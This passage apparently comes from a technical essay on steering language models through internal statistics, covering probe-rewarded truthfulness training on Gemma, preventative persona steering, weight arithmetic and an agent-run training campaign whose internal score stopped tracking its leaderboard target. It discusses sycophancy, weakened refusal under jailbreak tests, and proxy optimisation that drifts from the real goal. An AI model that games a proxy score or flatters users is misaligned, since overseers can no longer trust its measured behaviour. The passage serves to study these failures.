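The largest apparent success from rewarding a probe is by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, whose work was mentioned earlier for its frozen scoring model. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The team fitted one probe to find factual claims and another to flag those likely to be false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives it again in a separate context and maintains, corrects or retracts it. Two more probes, fitted to about 628,000 graded attempts, score the corrections and retractions.

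Training rewarded only these attempts, not the original answers, and the probe's score was one of several terms in the reward. An unreadable attempt earned −0.2, and one that was vague or mentioned the correction exercise earned 0. A readable and specific correction earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction could earn at most about two thirds as much as the best correction, and an adjustable penalty kept retractions near 40% of the total. Another penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

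The headline 58% fall in false claims comes from a system that also runs the probes while the model answers and inserts its corrections into the text. The published figures let us compare training and probes, separately and together. The last column removes false claims the model successfully corrected or retracted, and adds true claims it wrongly changed. All figures are averages over three seeds.

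| System | False claims written per answer | False claims left after corrections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no probes | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |

(The headline figure of 58% also uses the probes to choose among 32 attempts at each correction.)

More than half of the headline effect could be obtained without any training on the probes. Inserting corrections makes the model write fewer false claims later in the same answer, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that it avoids building on early errors and becomes more careful in general. Training alone achieved 10%, which is the figure to quote for the effect of optimising the probe by itself. That change in behaviour is real, and it is interesting because the reward never scored the original answers.

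Two comparisons suggest that the probe's information mattered. In a single run, fine-tuning directly on the labelled attempts reduced false claims by 39% with the probes running and by essentially nothing without them. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own written grades made the model less truthful. Shuffling the probe's scores among attempts would be a closer control than either, but together these comparisons make it unlikely that just any reward would have worked as well.

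The model's general abilities changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less. The model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague. The clearest side effect was that the trained model almost never left a true claim alone when a probe flagged it, whereas the original model did so between 29% and 44% of the time.

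Training never favoured standing by a flagged claim, because maintaining the claim earned a reward of 0, while a readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1 even if the probe scored it lower. With the probes running, the trained model wrongly changed about one true claim for every three false ones it resolved. In about 3% of answers, an intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. For instance, after correcting a detail about a real court case, the model said it had never heard of the case and kept retracting whatever it wrote next.

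The improvement lasted through all 360 training steps, and successful corrections were still becoming more common at the end. The probes also chose equally good corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's, which supports the second premise, that S still measures what it did before training. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Countdown runs also passed no gradient through their probe, and their accuracy still collapsed. The much larger set of labels, the extra reward terms and the drift penalty may all have helped, but the study doesn't separate their effects. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could change the result.

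One weakness concerning Y is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and the evaluation won't count it as an error. The team checked samples by hand, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the calculation, which is a difference between the average activations of responses with and without the trait:

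$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, uses these directions to steer a model during inference and fine-tuning. Steering during fine-tuning is called *preventative steering*. For example, to stop a model from learning sycophancy from its training data, the trainer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards.

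Suppose the strength of a trait is $y = \theta + c$, where θ comes from the weights and c from an added steering vector, and training fits the model to data where $y = 1$. Without steering, training moves θ from 0 to 1. With $c = 0.6$, θ only reaches 0.4, so the trait has strength 0.4 once the vector is removed. The trainer raises the statistic S during training to get less of the behaviour Y afterwards. Anyone who expected Y to move in the same direction as S would get the sign wrong, but the procedure could still give good control.

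In an independent test, preventative persona steering gave only partial control. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured the trait and how often the attempts to get harmful answers in the HarmBench test set succeeded. The table compares the results without steering to those at strength 3.

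| Model and trait | Trait after steering at 3 | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, steered at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

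Fine-tuning without steering had raised the traits to between 89% and 100%, so steering reduced hallucination by at most 30 points. Over the same range, attack success fell by 39 to 85 points. The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. For sycophancy, the effects on refusal were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score didn't change, but compliance with the unsafe requests in another test rose from 42% to 59%.

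Most of the changes in refusal made the models safer, so a developer might not mind them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that steering partly prevented this. If so, the vector may have been blocking the effects of fine-tuning in general, which would also explain why it affected refusal more than its own trait. Adding a random vector of the same length would test that, but the study didn't do this, and each result comes from a single run. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly moved, so the test that had been the main evidence that preventative steering is harmless would have missed the changes in refusal.

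*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that adding a vector for an "evil" trait during reinforcement learning can stop the model from learning its task. It also describes a defence that penalises changes to the model, but a small amount of ordinary training could undo that defence.

Measured against the five requirements, the two methods come out as follows.

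| Requirement | Rewarding probes for accuracy | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Not tested | Only positive strengths tested |
| Few side effects | Mostly, except for flagged true claims | No, for refusal |
| New inputs | Yes, on new questions from the same collection | Effect differs widely between models and traits |
| Stronger optimisation | Yes, up to 360 steps | Trait only partly suppressed at the greatest strength |
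| Later training | Not tested | Not tested |

### Adding and subtracting weights

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) drops the internal statistic altogether. The trainer fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

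For a small α, Y changes by about $\alpha\,\nabla Y\cdot(\theta_+-\theta_-)$, which changes sign when α does, so the first requirement holds almost by construction. Side effects arise because the same formula applies to every other behaviour. If the two copies differ in how often they refuse requests, for example, refusal will move along with Y.

Changing a model's weights is closer to steering than it looks. If a layer computes $Wx$, changing its weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W x$ to its output, which is a steering vector that depends on the input. With $\Delta W = v u^\top$, the added vector is $(u\cdot x)\,v$, so the strength of the push along $v$ varies with the input and is zero where $u\cdot x = 0$, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends this to a first-order equivalence between weight changes and activation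 changes for whole networks. Learned shifts at the output of each block came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, while training only 0.04% as many parameters.

According to the paper, the equivalence is local and may not hold for large changes. The same is true of the estimate of $\Delta Y$ above. A developer who measures the effect of weight arithmetic at α = 0.1 learns the slope there, but the behaviour and side effects may not follow that slope up to α = 2. She therefore has to test the fourth requirement at the strength she intends to use.

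### When the score and the goal part company

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear record of a case where optimising a statistic stopped giving control over the outcome. The system, built at Amazon, uses AI agents to improve a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition, with no human involved between set-up and the final entry. In each round, eight agents try different training recipes, and another uses the results to plan the next round. The agents' internal development score had the role of S and the competition's leaderboard score that of Y, although the internal score measures answers rather than activations.

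| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard | Leaderboard gain per unit of internal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.25 |

For two rounds, raising the internal score was a good way to raise the leaderboard score. In round 3, the agents found that they could raise the model's score on equations, its weakest subject, from a long-standing ceiling of about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When the agents gave equations less weight in training, the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. Together, these results were good evidence that equations were not what limited the model on the leaderboard. For round 4, the planning agent asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard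 score while lowering the internal one.

Across the five rounds, the two scores correlate at 0.88, which most people would accept as proof of a good proxy. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues against judging a surrogate by correlation. Its model is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimising a surrogate also uses feedback, and it is useful as long as each change proposed to improve the surrogate also improves the target. The last column of the table roughly measures how often this happens, and it collapses in round 3, which the high correlation hides.

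The same idea applies to the medical case. Irregular beats still predicted death among patients, but the drugs reduced irregular beats without reducing deaths. A developer should therefore measure Y separately at several points in training, compare each gain in S with the gain in Y since the last check, and stop when Y no longer improves.

The A-Evolve figures don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Shi and colleagues stress that they ran the campaign only once. The leaderboard scores have two decimal places, so a gain of 0.01 could be almost nothing, and the entire change after round 2 is 0.02. The planning agent also treated the leaderboard as the final authority when choosing what to try next. By round 4 the leaderboard had become a target as well, and checking whether it still matched the model's reasoning ability would have required another set of problems the agents had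 never used.
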